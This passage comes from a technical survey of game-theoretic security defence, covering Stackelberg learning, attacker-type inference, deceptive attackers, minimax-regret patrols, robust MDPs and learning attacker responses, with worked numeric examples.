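Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The seventh step has to include every type, even though only one has just attacked, because a change in the defender's strategy can make the others change their attacks too.

The patrol example has only one state. Suppose all the estimates start at zero, $\alpha$ is 0.1, and type B attacks target 1 while the guard is at target 2. The defender's entry for that outcome becomes 0.1 × (−10) = −1, and type B's becomes 0.1 × 6 = 0.6. If the prior is 0.9 and the discount factor is 0.8, the correct long-run value for the defender is −1.65/0.2 = −8.25. Its discounted value is 0.8 × (−8.25) = −6.6, so the entry should settle at −10 − 6.6 = −16.6. Every other entry in the defender's tables also includes this −6.6, so the best patrol is the same as for a single night.

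The defender still has to supply every type's payoffs, because the simulator must return the attacker's reward in the fourth step. Sengupta and Kambhampati simulate the attackers because learning from real ones would take far too many attacks. They add that a defender who interacts with a real attacker should update the type probabilities after each attack.

A simulator can replace guesswork about the system. Sengupta and Kambhampati suggest launching real attacks against a test copy of the site to see which succeed, and measuring the cost of a switch by the traffic it disrupts. They left both for later work and relied instead on published severity scores and existing cost estimates. But no test on the defender's own servers can measure how much a thief wants the customer records. If the simulator sets type A's gain from target 1 at 1.9 instead of 2, more training only brings the defender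 closer to the wrong patrol, which loses 7.59.

### Whether the algorithm converges

Sengupta and Kambhampati state that BSS-Q converges to a strong Stackelberg equilibrium (SSE) of the whole game. In their proof, they try to show that each update is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two sets of estimates closer together by a fixed factor. This property makes repeated use of the Bellman equation converge in an MDP.

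The proof leaves out the effect of the attacker's table on the defender's value. In the patrol with type A alone, if the attacker's gain from target 1 rises from 2 to 3, the defender's SSE loss rises from 1 to 1.33, even though the defender's table is unchanged. If the value were a contraction in the defender's table, it could not change while that table stayed the same. The proof also calculates the attacker's value as if the defender chose the strategy that is best for the attacker. In the patrol, that would give type A a value of 6 per night, but type A gets 1.5 in the SSE.

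The algorithm may still converge despite these gaps. *Policy Iteration for Two-Player General-Sum Stochastic Stackelberg Games* examines earlier methods that share its central step, which is to solve a one-period Stackelberg game built from long-run values. The paper finds that these methods can settle on a poor policy.

Its two-state game shows how this can happen, with no stationary commitment that is best from both states. The leader earns 1 for every period the follower stays in the current state. Suppose the follower earns 1 by moving to the other state, but the leader can impose a penalty of 2 there without reducing its own payoff. With a discount factor of 0.9, if the leader promises to penalise the follower in the second state, the follower stays in the first, since moving would gain it 1 now and lose it 1.8 later. The leader then earns 10 in total.

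Now suppose the leader uses the one-period method and starts with all values at zero. Moving earns the follower 1, so it moves. The leader gets nothing whether or not it imposes the penalty. Suppose it breaks this tie by not imposing the penalty in either state. The follower's values then rise equally in both states, so it has the same reason to move in the next round of calculation. The leader's value stays at zero in every round because the method treats the value of the other state as fixed, and so doesn't account for how a threat there would help.

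The one-period method reaches the equilibrium if followers look only one period ahead. Attackers in the web application have no reason to look further, so convergence is plausible there. Convergence is less certain in the test on placing intrusion detectors, where a successful attack moves the game to a new state.

Zero-sum games are also safer because they have the contraction property, as *Zero-Sum Stochastic Stackelberg Games* proves. For equilibria without commitment, *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) explains that Shapley's method for zero-sum games has no counterpart in general games, because a general game has no single well-defined value.

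BSS-Q also considers only policies that depend only on the current state. This rules out threats based on past attacks and prevents the defender from using those attacks to infer the attacker's type. If the same type B attacker hit target 1 fifty nights in a row, the defender would still guard it only a quarter of the time.

### When the same attacker keeps coming back

If the attacker's type stays the same from one period to the next, each attack is evidence about it. The type becomes a hidden part of the state, and the defender solves a partially observable MDP (POMDP). After attack $a$ against strategy $x$, the defender updates the belief $b$ by Bayes' rule:

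$$b'(\theta)=\frac{b(\theta)\,P(a\mid x,\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}b(\theta')\,P(a\mid x,\theta')}.$$

In the patrol example, one attack reveals the attacker's type if the attacker simply best-responds each night. When the guard is at target 1 slightly more than a quarter of the time, type A attacks target 2 and type B attacks target 1. From the second night, the defender can use the best patrol against that type, and loses about 1 per night to type A or 2.5 to type B. With a prior of 0.9 on type A, the expected loss over ten nights is 1.65 + 9 × 1.15 = 12. A defender who never updated would lose 16.5.

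Here the best patrol for the first night also happens to be informative, but in general a defender may have to choose between a good result now and better information for later. *Playing Repeated Stackelberg Games with Unknown Opponents* (Marecki, Tesauro and Segal, 2012) studies this choice. The attacker's type is fixed throughout the game, and the attacker best-responds in each round without considering later rounds. The defender has a prior over the attacker's payoffs and wants to maximize its own total payoff over all rounds.

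In their airport example, the defender's payoffs are:

| | Attack on terminal 1 | Attack on terminal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol terminal 1 | 6 | −2 |
| Patrol terminal 2 | 3 | 1 |

The defender initially thinks that the attacker is equally likely to strike either terminal, whichever one is patrolled. In a single round, both patrols have an expected payoff of 2. Over two rounds, the expected total is 6 if the defender starts at terminal 1 but only 4.5 if the defender starts at terminal 2. If the defender patrols terminal 1 and the attacker strikes there, the defender gets 6 in that round and can repeat the patrol to get another 6. If the attacker strikes terminal 2, the defender can change the patrol. Starting at terminal 2 also reveals how the attacker responds to that patrol, but this information is less useful because the possible payoffs, 3 and 1, are closer together.

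Marecki and colleagues prove that the repeated game is equivalent to an MDP whose state is the history of strategies and responses. The defender can calculate the probability of each response from the prior and the history. An MDP can therefore model an attacker who reacts to the defender's strategy, provided the defender's action is a mixed strategy, the attacker reacts only to the current strategy, and the defender has a prior over the attacker's payoffs.

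There are too many histories to list, so the method samples them with Monte Carlo tree search. The computer draws an attacker from the prior, plays all the rounds against it, records the defender's total payoff, and repeats this many thousands of times. It runs more trials on strategies that have done well so far. Attackers who respond differently end up in different branches of the tree, so each branch contains only attackers who fit the history that leads to it.

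With three possible patrols, four possible attacks and probabilities in steps of 0.25, the search took 15,300 trials and 13 seconds for a two-round game, and 512,000 trials and 19 minutes for a 16-round game. With finer steps of 1/16, the search had not converged after a million trials in a six-round game. A defender may need fine steps because the best patrol is often right next to a point where the attacker changes targets.

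One shortcut rules out some patrols without trying them, because an attacker who hits the same target under two patrols will also hit it under any mixture of them. In a ten-round game with two patrols, two attacks and steps of 1/8, this reduced the number of trials from over 1.2 million to about 670,000, but reduced the running time by only 15%.

The defender learns which of two attacks the attacker prefers, but not by how much. In the patent, a guard spends 45% of the time at each of two doors and 10% at a third. If the attacker chooses the first door, the defender learns that it is worth more to the attacker than the second. If a failed attack is worth nothing, the first door must also be worth at least about 1.6 (0.9/0.55) times as much as the third. In the next patrol, the guard spends 50% of the time at the first door and 25% at each of the others. If the attacker still chooses the first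 door, it must be worth at least 1.5 (0.75/0.5) times as much as the second.

### Types defined by behaviour

A POMDP can also use types that have no payoffs. Le and Stadler (2025), in *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model*, model a public benchmark in which a defender protects a network of 11 machines. One attacker, B-line, knows the layout and heads straight for the main server. Another, Meander, explores the network and tries to take over every machine it finds. Both follow fixed rules, so the defender needs to know the rules but not any payoffs behind them.

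The defender can't see how far the attacker has got, and the network has about 10³⁹ possible states. Le and Stadler approximate the defender's belief with a particle filter, which keeps a collection of guesses about the state. After each action, the filter runs the guesses forward in a simulator and keeps those that produce the alerts the defender saw. A neural network then receives one of these guesses, drawn at random, and chooses the next action.

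Over 100 steps, this defender scored an average of −12.8 against B-line and −11.6 against Meander, where 0 would mean no losses. The benchmark's previous leader scored −13.8 and −16.6. But Le and Stadler trained a separate defender for each attacker, so neither defender had to work out which attacker it faced. Each guess in the particle filter could include the attacker's type, and the share of guesses with a given type would then be the defender's belief that it faces that type.

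A defender who doesn't know the attacker's type would do badly by drawing one guess at random and treating it as certain. In the patrol example with equally likely types, a defender who did this and used the best patrol against the guessed type would lose 3.5 on average, compared with 2.75 for the best patrol against both types. A neural network trained on random guesses can learn some caution, but it still can't infer from one guess how uncertain the defender is.

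### When the attacker hides its goal

The defender's inferences give the attacker a reason to mislead. In the patrol example, suppose the guard is at target 1 with probability 0.26. Type A expects 1.56 from target 2 and 1.48 from target 1, so it gives up only 0.08 by hitting target 1 and passing for type B. The defender then raises the probability of guarding target 1 to 0.74, and on the second night type A hits target 2, expecting 4.44. Its total over the two nights is 5.92, compared with 3.12 if it had hit target 2 both times. The defender loses 10.4 instead of 2.1.

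After the second night, the defender has a record that neither type would produce by best-responding each night. The attacker could be deceptive or of a type missing from the list, but the defender can't use Bayes' rule to tell which, because the prior gave both possibilities zero probability. Bollini and colleagues study a leader who starts without any list of types.

Huang and Zhu (2018), in *Adaptive Strategic Cyber Defense for Advanced Persistent Threats in Critical Infrastructure Networks*, include this kind of deception in a model of a chemical plant. The defender watches a user who may be legitimate or an intruder. The user's type is a number from 0 to 1 that represents how much damage the user could do. Two counts summarise the defender's belief about the type, and their starting values of 1 and 2 imply an average threat of 1/3. A suspicious action, such as a request for higher access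 rights, adds 1 to the first count, and a quiet step adds 1 to the second. The counts are part of the state, so the defender can plan for how its belief will change.

Two suspicious actions raise the average threat to 3/5, and two quiet steps lower it to 1/5. Suppose the most dangerous user could do damage of 100 at the plant and attacking is free. A protective measure that stops the attack is worth up to 60 to the defender after the suspicious actions, but only 20 after the quiet steps. An intruder can therefore gain by staying quiet. Huang and Zhu find that attackers tend to be stealthy while they move through the network and aggressive once they reach the plant. The update rule doesn't allow for this, because it assumes that more dangerous users act suspiciously more often.

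*Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2019) treats the attacker's deception and the defender's inference as one game. Inverse reinforcement learning infers what someone wants from what they do, and it usually assumes they aren't trying to hide it. In this game, the attacker knows its own goal, while the defender has only a prior over that goal, which is common knowledge. Both see every past action, and the attacker knows that the defender is learning from these actions.

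The defender can't simply apply Bayes' rule, because that requires knowing how often an attacker with each goal would choose each action. These frequencies depend on how much the attacker is bluffing, which the defender doesn't know. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem with a second game, the dual game, in which the attacker also chooses its goal. The defender replaces the probability of each goal with a number that acts as a bonus or handicap for an attacker with that goal. The defender then plans the next action and how to revise these numbers after each possible attack. This requires only the observed actions and states, and it gives the defender's equilibrium strategy in the original game.

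They illustrate the benefit of learning during play with a thief who visits either a museum or a gallery on each of two nights. The thief values the museum at 2/3 and the gallery at 1/3, and a guard at the same place halves the thief's expected gain from that visit. A guard who relies on records of an earlier thief with the opposite preferences stays at the gallery, so the thief visits the museum both nights and gains 4/3 in total. If the guard instead tosses a coin to choose a place on the first night, sees the thief visit the museum and goes there on the second, the thief's expected total falls to 5/6.

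But this thief makes no attempt to hide its goal. If it visits the gallery first, it expects to gain 1/4. The guard then goes to the gallery on the second night, and the thief gains 2/3 from the museum, for a total of 11/12. Against a guard who always follows the clue, bluffing therefore pays. If the two sets of tastes are equally likely at the start, the guard does best to follow the clue only seven times in eight:

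| Guard's plan for the second night | Gain if the thief is open | Gain if the thief bluffs |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin again | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Always follow the clue | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Follow the clue with probability 7/8 | 0.875 | 0.875 |

In equilibrium, the thief bluffs half the time, so the guard learns nothing about the thief's preferences from the first visit. The guard still acts as if that visit were sincere more than half the time, because otherwise the thief would have no reason to bluff.

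Zhang and colleagues also tested their method on small random networks with up to 64 states. The attacker gained less against this method than against defenders who had learned its goal from past attacks. The researchers suggest that an attacker can deceive only for a limited time, because it eventually has to pursue its real goal.

The method assumes the game is zero-sum for every possible attacker goal, so if the thief cares more about the museum, a theft there also hurts the guard more. In the patrol example, the defender loses 10 at target 1 and 4 at target 2 whatever the attacker wants, so the method doesn't apply. A defender with fixed losses would have to solve a game with hidden goals and payoffs that need not be zero-sum, where the contraction property the method relies on is no longer guaranteed.

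## Planning for the worst case when no prior is available

A defender can often list the attacker types it might face without knowing how likely each one is. Let $\Theta$ be the list, and let $L_\theta(x)$ be the defender's expected loss from strategy $x$ when an attacker of type $\theta$ best-responds to it. Without a prior, the defender can choose $x$ in three ways.

A cautious defender minimises the largest loss that any type on the list could cause:

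$$\min_x\ \max_{\theta\in\Theta}\ L_\theta(x).$$

The defender can instead minimise the largest regret, which here means the loss compared with the best strategy for the attacker who turns up:

$$\min_x\ \max_{\theta\in\Theta}\ \Big[L_\theta(x)-\min_{x'}L_\theta(x')\Big].$$

This regret compares strategies that the defender could have chosen at the outset. Unlike a learning algorithm's regret, it doesn't build up over time.

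The remaining option is to do without a list and assume a zero-sum attacker, who gains whatever the defender loses.

### Minimax regret in the patrol example

Suppose the attacker is either type A, who prefers target 2, or type B, who prefers target 1. With the best patrol for each type, the defender would lose 1 to type A and 2.5 to type B. If the guard is at target 1 with probability $p$ between 1/4 and 3/4, type A hits target 2 and type B hits target 1. The defender's regret is then $4p-1$ against type A and $10(1-p)-2.5$ against type B. The defender minimizes the larger regret by making the two equal, at $p=17/28$, or about 0.61, where both are 1.43.

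| Patrol | Probability of guarding target 1 | Loss to type A | Loss to type B | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best against type A | 0.25 | 1.00 | 7.50 | 5.00 |
| Minimax regret | 0.61 | 2.43 | 3.93 | 1.43 |
| Maximin | 0.71 | 2.86 | 2.86 | 1.86 |
| Best against type B | 0.75 | 3.00 | 2.50 | 2.00 |

Minimising the largest loss gives the maximin patrol, and so does assuming a zero-sum attacker. Knowing the possible types doesn't improve the guarantee here, because between them the two types may hit either target.

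The minimax-regret patrol reduces the largest regret from 1.86 to 1.43, but it can lose 3.93, while the maximin patrol never loses more than 2.86. The minimax-regret patrol allows a higher loss to type B because type B would cause a large loss even under the best patrol. Over many attackers, it loses less than the maximin patrol only if more than five in seven are type A.

Minimax regret also depends heavily on which attacker types the defender considers. Suppose the defender adds a type C, who gains 6 from target 1 and nothing from target 2. The defender could stop type C by always guarding target 1, so any loss to type C counts as regret. The minimax-regret patrol then guards target 1 with probability 0.79 instead of 0.61, while the maximin patrol stays the same. A defender who uses minimax regret therefore needs a good reason for including each type, even though the rule doesn't require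 their probabilities.

### Payoff intervals

A defender may know roughly how much an attacker values a target. In *Security Games with Interval Uncertainty*, Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich (2013) represent each uncertain payoff by a range and look for the strategy with the best guaranteed result. Their algorithm runs in polynomial time, so it can handle much larger games than methods that use a prior. They also use intervals to approximate games with infinitely many attacker types, and find better solutions in less time than the best earlier methods.

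In the patrol example, suppose the attacker gains 6 from target 2 and somewhere between 1 and 3 from target 1. The defender can plan for the upper end of that range by guarding target 1 slightly more than a third of the time. This keeps the attacker away from target 1 wherever the true gain falls in the range, and the defender loses about 1.33. A rough range that includes the true gain is therefore much safer than a precise estimate that is slightly too low.

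A 2014 method minimised the largest regret over payoff intervals, but it assumed the defender's own payoffs were known exactly. *Making the most of Our Regrets* (Nguyen, Delle Fave and colleagues, 2015) removed that assumption for wildlife parks, where rangers often don't know how many animals live in an area. That number affects both the poacher's gain and the park's loss, so both are uncertain.

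Their algorithm, ARROW, has to consider infinitely many combinations of payoffs. It deals with them a few at a time:

1. Draw some payoffs at random from the intervals.
2. Find the patrol with the smallest maximum regret over these payoffs.
3. Search all the intervals for the payoffs that would make the defender regret this patrol most.
4. Add those payoffs to the sample and repeat until the search finds no larger regret.

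In one of their two-target games, the resulting patrol spends 35% of the time covering target 1. With the least favourable payoffs, the defender gets −0.14 from this patrol but would have got 2.06 from the best patrol for those payoffs, so the maximum regret is 2.20.

ARROW models poachers as more likely to choose areas with more animals and fewer patrols, rather than assuming that they best-respond. Nguyen and colleagues tested such models on 2,352 attacks in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park. Their best version, which also included the distance a poacher had to travel, scored 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model of perfectly rational poachers predicted the attacks very badly. In ten samples of 50 areas from the park, ARROW's patrols had a much smaller maximum regret than the rangers' actual patrols.

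A second version is for defenders with too little data to model the attacker's behaviour. It assumes that the attacker is perfectly rational and the game is zero-sum. This version solved games with 800 targets in an average of 53 seconds, whereas ARROW and a general-purpose solver each took about 20 minutes for 200 targets.

The defender can also use regret to decide where to gather information. In simulations with 25 areas, Nguyen and colleagues sent a drone to the areas that contributed most to the maximum regret, and each visit halved the uncertainty there. Over five flights, this reduced regret significantly more than flying at random.

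### Attackers who nearly best-respond

Gan and colleagues, whose defender plans for the worst of the attacker's nearly optimal responses, define the set of those responses as

$$BR_\delta(x)=\Big\{a:\ u_A(x,a)>\max_{a'}u_A(x,a')-\delta\Big\}.$$

The tolerance $\delta$ can cover an attacker who misjudges the patrol as well as mistaken payoffs.

Against type A, the defender has to make target 2 better for the attacker than target 1 by at least $\delta$. This requires $6p-2(1-p)\ge\delta$, so the guard should be at target 1 with probability $(2+\delta)/8$. The defender then loses $1+\delta/2$. With a tolerance of $\delta=1$, for example, the loss is 1.5. Once $\delta$ reaches about 3.7, the defender can do no better than maximin.

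In general, the defender's guaranteed payoff falls from the level of the strong Stackelberg equilibrium (SSE) towards the maximin level as $\delta$ grows. Gan and colleagues also prove a bound on this fall. Suppose that, for every attack, some defender strategy makes that attack the attacker's best choice by a margin of at least $\Delta$. Then, for any $\delta$ below $\Delta$, the defender loses at most a fraction $\delta/\Delta$ of its payoff range compared with the SSE. In the patrol example $\Delta$ is 2, so the bound allows a tolerance of $\delta = 1$ to raise the loss by up to 5, but the actual rise is 0.5.

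A worst-case plan is harder to compute than an ordinary strong Stackelberg equilibrium (SSE). Even a close approximation is NP-hard to find in general, though the problem is manageable if the attacker has only a few options.

### Robust MDPs

When a defender plans over many periods, it can include the possible attackers in the MDP. A robust MDP has a set $U_s$ of possible models for each state $s$ instead of one known model. Choi and Li (2025), in *Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions*, use this form of the Bellman equation:

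$$V(s)=\max_d\ \min_{\theta\in U_s}\Big[R(s,d;\theta)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,d;\theta)\,V(s')\Big].$$

The equation uses the worst model for each state and action separately, a property called rectangularity. The defender in effect faces a second player, usually called nature, who picks a model after every action. Nature's choice affects the reward and the next state, and nature's payoff is the negative of the defender's. The robust MDP is therefore a zero-sum stochastic game, and applying the equation repeatedly converges to the game's value, as in Shapley's theory. A defender who chose an MDP to avoid guessing the attacker's payoffs has in effect assumed that they are the negative of the defender's own.

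Nature sees the defender's action in this version, so the defender gains nothing by randomising. In the patrol example, the solution is to keep the guard at target 1 and lose 4. To recover the maximin patrol, nature has to choose a model before the defender draws an action:

$$V(s)=\max_x\ \min_{\theta\in U_s}\ \sum_d x(d)\Big[R(s,d;\theta)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,d;\theta)\,V(s')\Big].$$

The loss then falls to 2.86, so a robust MDP can be too pessimistic just because it assumes the attacker can see tonight's draw.

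Both equations also let nature replace the attacker from one period to the next. This is reasonable if a new attacker arrives every period, but too pessimistic if the same one stays. Suppose a website faces a specialist who can break into only one kind of database, causing a loss of 60 per period, and the defender doesn't know which kind. The site starts on MySQL, and switching to PostgreSQL costs 20. A defender who waits for a break-in and then switches loses at most 80 in total, because the same specialist can't break into PostgreSQL. But in the robust MDP, the defender may face a PostgreSQL specialist after switching. If nature sees the defender's action before choosing, the solution is to stay on MySQL and lose up to 60 every period. If nature has to choose first, the solution is to keep switching at random, for an average loss of 40 per period.

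Choi and Li reduce this pessimism by shrinking the set of models as evidence arrives. In their main simulation, a surveillance aircraft moves between 12 locations, each with one of three kinds of threat. The planner starts by treating all three kinds as possible at every location. After each observation, it updates their probabilities, drops those that have become unlikely, and plans for the worst of the rest. The method does use a prior, under which the three kinds are equally likely, but only to decide which to drop.

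They compared this planner with one that never shrinks the list and one that trusts the most probable threat. The table gives averages over 100 runs of up to 2,000 steps, where an exposure means that a threat has detected or otherwise compromised the aircraft:

| Planner | Information gathered | Exposures | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking list | 5,882 | 39 | 9,861 |
| Fixed list | 1,488 | 90 | 191 |
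| Most probable threat only | 6,780 | 241 | −7,782 |

The planner with the fixed list gathered the least information but had more than twice as many exposures as the one with the shrinking list. In this simulation, each type of threat has its own best sensing method, so identifying the threat makes the aircraft safer and more productive. The threats follow fixed patterns and don't react to the aircraft's policy, so the results don't show how well the method would work against an attacker who imitated another type.

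### Uncertain MDPs

An uncertain MDP keeps each possible attacker the same from start to finish. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, define it as a finite set $\mathcal M$ of MDPs with the same states, actions and discount factor. Their rewards, transition probabilities and starting points may differ. One of these MDPs is the true one throughout. If $V(M,\pi)$ is the value of policy $\pi$ in model $M$ and $V^*(M)$ is the best achievable value there, the minimax-regret policy is

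$$\pi^{\text{reg}}\in\arg\min_\pi\ \max_{M\in\mathcal M}\big[V^*(M)-V(M,\pi)\big].$$

The patrol calculation has this form if the defender's action is the probability $p$ and each attacker type is a separate one-state MDP. If the action is where to send the guard, the model can't represent types A and B, because their attacks depend on $p$.

Keeping the attacker fixed makes the problem much harder to solve. Lutz and colleagues prove that finding even one minimax-regret policy is NP-hard, by converting the logic problem 3-SAT into an uncertain MDP. Solving 3-SAT means assigning true or false to each variable so that every clause in a list is satisfied, where any of three conditions satisfies a clause. Each variable becomes a state, and the policy's action in that state sets the variable's value. Each clause becomes an MDP that gives a reward of 1 if the policy satisfies the clause. A policy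 with no regret therefore satisfies every clause.

The policies in the study depend only on the current state, so the defender in the database specialist example could not wait for a break-in and then switch unless the state recorded break-ins. Lutz and colleagues instead assume that the decision-maker learns the true model just before acting and can choose from a small number of policies prepared in advance. On six kinds of test problem, including disaster rescue and machine maintenance, going from one policy to two always reduced regret the most, and in two cases it eliminated regret.

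A defender could likewise prepare one patrol for type A and another for type B, and would have no regret if it learned the attacker's type before the first night. Attackers seldom reveal their type in advance, so the result mainly shows the value of good intelligence, which would remove a regret of 1.43 in the patrol example.

### When the attacker solves the MDP

An attacker who moves through a network also has to plan several steps ahead. Ma, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Sensor Allocation against Attackers with Uncertain Intentions*, therefore model the attacker's planning as an MDP. The defender places a limited number of sensors, and an attack ends when it reaches one. The attacker knows where the sensors are and plans the best route around them. The defender knows how the attacker can move but has only a list of possible reward functions, one for each type of attacker. The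 defender then chooses the sensor positions that minimise the largest regret across these types.

The method was tested on an eight-by-eight grid with stores of cash, gold and diamonds. One type of attacker values the cash at 15 and the gold and diamonds at 12 each, while the other values the cash at 12 and the gold and diamonds at 15 each. Either type starts from one of two entry points and sometimes slips sideways as it moves.

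In the zero-sum version, the defender loses whatever the attacker gains. With two sensors, the best positions against the cash-seeker limit its expected gain to 5.96, and the best positions against the other type limit its expected gain to 6.56. The minimax-regret positions allow gains of 6.12 and 7.04, so the largest regret is 0.48. Preparing for the wrong type gives a regret of 0.89 or 1.49.

Ma and colleagues also tested a version in which the defender has its own losses: 15 for the cash and 10 for each of the other stores. The largest regret in each version was:

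| Sensors | Zero-sum | Separate payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 1.19 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

Regret can rise when the defender gets another sensor, even though the damage falls, because a defender who knew the attacker's type would make better use of that sensor. Four sensors block every route, so the attacker's type no longer matters. The zero-sum problems took less than a second to solve, while the other problems took between 77 seconds and three hours.

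In the patrol example, the defender starts with its own losses and assumes the attacker gains the same amounts, which leads to the maximin patrol and a guarantee against every attacker. The sensor model is also zero-sum, but its defender starts with the attacker's possible gains and treats them as its own losses. This makes sense for theft or poaching, where the attacker takes what the defender loses, but it guarantees nothing if the defender's real losses are different. For types A and B, this approach would put the guard at target 1 half the time, and the defender's actual loss to type B would be 5, compared with 2.86 under the maximin patrol.

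*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* also uses a zero-sum game, but varies what the attacker knows about the defence. The attacker may see which machines the defender protects, have uncertain beliefs about which ones are protected, or know nothing and treat every arrangement of protected machines as equally likely.

In a small example, the defender can protect one of four machines. An attack by either of two short routes succeeds with probability 0.80 if the route is unprotected, and an attack by a longer route succeeds with probability 0.35. An attacker who sees the defence takes an unprotected short route. If the defender shapes the attacker's beliefs with misleading clues, the attacker's average probability of success falls from 0.80 to 0.60.

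The study considers only fixed placements, because organisations find randomised ones hard to carry out. But randomising would help more than deception in this example. If the defender protected each short route half the time, an attacker who knew these probabilities but not the current placement would succeed with probability 0.40.

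## Learning the attacker's responses, and attackers who mislead the learner

Most of the worst-case plans above don't use information from observed attacks. A defender who faces the same attacker many times can instead try different commitments and watch which target the attacker chooses. The defender can reach the strong Stackelberg equilibrium (SSE) this way, even without ever finding out the attacker's payoffs.

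### Responses are enough

In the linear programs that find the SSE, the attacker's payoffs only mark out which commitments provoke each attack. The commitments that provoke attack $a$ form its best-response region:

$$X_a=\{x:\ u_A(x,a)\ge u_A(x,a')\ \text{for every attack } a'\}.$$

A defender who knows the regions can solve the programs using only its own payoffs. In the patrol example, the attacker hits target 1 if the guard spends less than a quarter of the time there, and target 2 if the guard spends more than a quarter of the time at target 1. An attacker who gains 20 and 60 from the two targets has the same regions as one who gains 2 and 6. The defender could not tell these two attackers apart from any record of their responses, but the same patrol is best against both.

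The defender can find the switching point by repeated halving. With the guard always at target 2 the attacker would hit target 1, and with the guard always at target 1 it would hit target 2, so the switching point is somewhere between 0 and 1. Each attack then halves the range. The table assumes that the attacker hits target 1 when the two targets are equally attractive:

| Probability of guarding target 1 | Target attacked | Expected loss | Range left for the switching point |
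|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | 2.00 | 0 to 1/2 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 7.50 | 1/4 to 1/2 |
| 3/8 | 2 | 1.50 | 1/4 to 3/8 |
| 5/16 | 2 | 1.25 | 1/4 to 5/16 |
| 9/32 | 2 | 1.13 | 1/4 to 9/32 |

After five halvings, the range is 1/32 wide. The upper end is safe, because the attacker has already hit target 2 there. A defender who stays there loses at most 4 × 1/32 = 0.125 more per attack than the optimal loss of 1.

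The defender loses 13.4 over the five attacks of the search, compared with 5 for a defender who knew the switching point and 14.3 for one who used the maximin patrol. If the attacker instead breaks the tie at 1/4 by hitting target 2, the next three patrols are all on the wrong side of the switching point, and the defender loses 27.7 during the search. Even then, by the thirteenth attack the defender has lost less in total than under maximin.

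A more cautious defender could start at 1/2 and lower the probability by 1/32 at a time until the attacker changes targets. This takes nine or ten attacks but puts the guard on the wrong side only once, so the total loss is 20 or 21. Either way, the defender must keep each new patrol long enough for the attacker to learn its probabilities, so a few attacks may take months.

Learning the attacker's payoffs can lose the defender more than the knowledge could save. In *Learning to Play Stackelberg Security Games*, Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia describe a game in which an attack on target 1 is catastrophic if the guard is elsewhere, while an attack on target 2 loses the defender only 1. One possible attacker values target 1 twice as much as target 2, and an equally likely one values them the same. Guarding target 1 three-fifths of the time would reveal which attacker it is, because only the first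 would still attack target 1. Suppose the catastrophe loses the defender 1,000 and the game lasts 100 nights. This test would lose 200 on average on the first night. Guarding target 1 two-thirds of the time would keep either attacker away from it and lose about 67 over the whole game. Perfect knowledge of the attacker could reduce that loss by at most 17.

### Searching when there are many targets

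With two targets, there is one switching point on a line. With more, the regions are many-sided shapes in a space with many dimensions, and the defender has to find the flat boundaries between them. Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala (2009), in *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To*, do this as follows:

1. Try random commitments until every attack has occurred at least once.
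2. Treat every attack's region as if it could cover the whole space.
3. Pick a commitment that could still belong to either of two regions, and see which attack it provokes.
4. Draw a line from there to a commitment that provoked a different attack, and halve it repeatedly to find a point on a boundary.
5. Search along short lines around that point until there are enough boundary points to fix the whole boundary.
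6. Shrink the two regions accordingly, and repeat from step 3 until no regions overlap.

The third step is needed because a line between two known points can pass through the region of another attack. Without this step, the defender would find boundaries with that region and miss the boundary it was looking for.

If the defender has $d$ actions and the attacker has $k$, the method needs on the order of $Fk\log k+dk^2L$ observed responses, where $L$ is the number of bits of precision and $1/F$ is the share of the space that the smallest relevant region fills. Both terms can be very large. If that region fills a millionth of the space, random trials need about a million attempts to hit it. With 10 guards and 100 targets, $d$ is about 17 trillion.

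Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2014), in *Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity*, avoid both problems in security games. They search over the coverage probabilities, of which there are only 100 in that example, and they don't reconstruct the boundaries. The defender can find the best commitment within a region by checking whether given commitments are inside it, which only requires trying each one and seeing which target the attacker hits.

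To discover new regions, the defender leaves almost no cover on targets that the attacker has never hit, while improving its cover of the others. If the attacker then hits a new target, the defender has a starting point in that target's region. If the attacker still ignores those targets, guarding them would be a waste, so the defender has found its best commitment.

For $n$ targets, the number of responses needed grows roughly as $n^{6.5}L$. *Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To* (2019) reduces this to $n^3L$ with a simpler algorithm. For 10 targets, ignoring constant factors, the number falls from 3.2 million to 1,000 responses for each bit of precision. Every response is an attack, so even 1,000 may be far too many. Blum and colleagues say that the approach is questionable against terrorists but reasonable for routine operations against smugglers.

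These guarantees also require every region to have a minimum size. Suppose attacks on all targets but one are very harmful, and the attacker chooses the harmless target only under one exact set of coverage probabilities. The defender could search indefinitely without finding that set.

Bacchiocchi, Bollini and colleagues (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games*, found further problems in the 2019 algorithm for general games. Besides a minimum region size, the algorithm requires that no two boundaries coincide and that not too many meet at one point. It also assumes that an indifferent attacker breaks ties the way the algorithm needs, which a real attacker has no reason to do.

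Even when all this holds, the algorithm can fail. If the only known point in a region is on the edge of the space of strategies, the halving can end at that edge, where there is no room to search around the point. The algorithm can also be extremely slow, because a randomly chosen commitment may be so close to a boundary that the number of halvings grows as $2^L$ for payoffs written with $L$ bits. With 20 bits, $2^L$ is about a million.

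Bacchiocchi and colleagues remove these requirements by limiting the precision of the random commitments and by testing points slightly inside a region instead of at its corners. The number of responses needed still grows exponentially unless either the defender's or the attacker's number of actions is fixed. No algorithm can avoid this growth in general games, but the structure of security games makes it avoidable there.

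### When the attackers vary

In *Commitment Without Regrets*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2015) let a different attacker arrive each round, in any order, from a list of $k$ types with known payoffs. They measure policy regret against the best fixed mixed strategy. Policy regret, unlike external regret, doesn't push the defender away from the SSE patrol.

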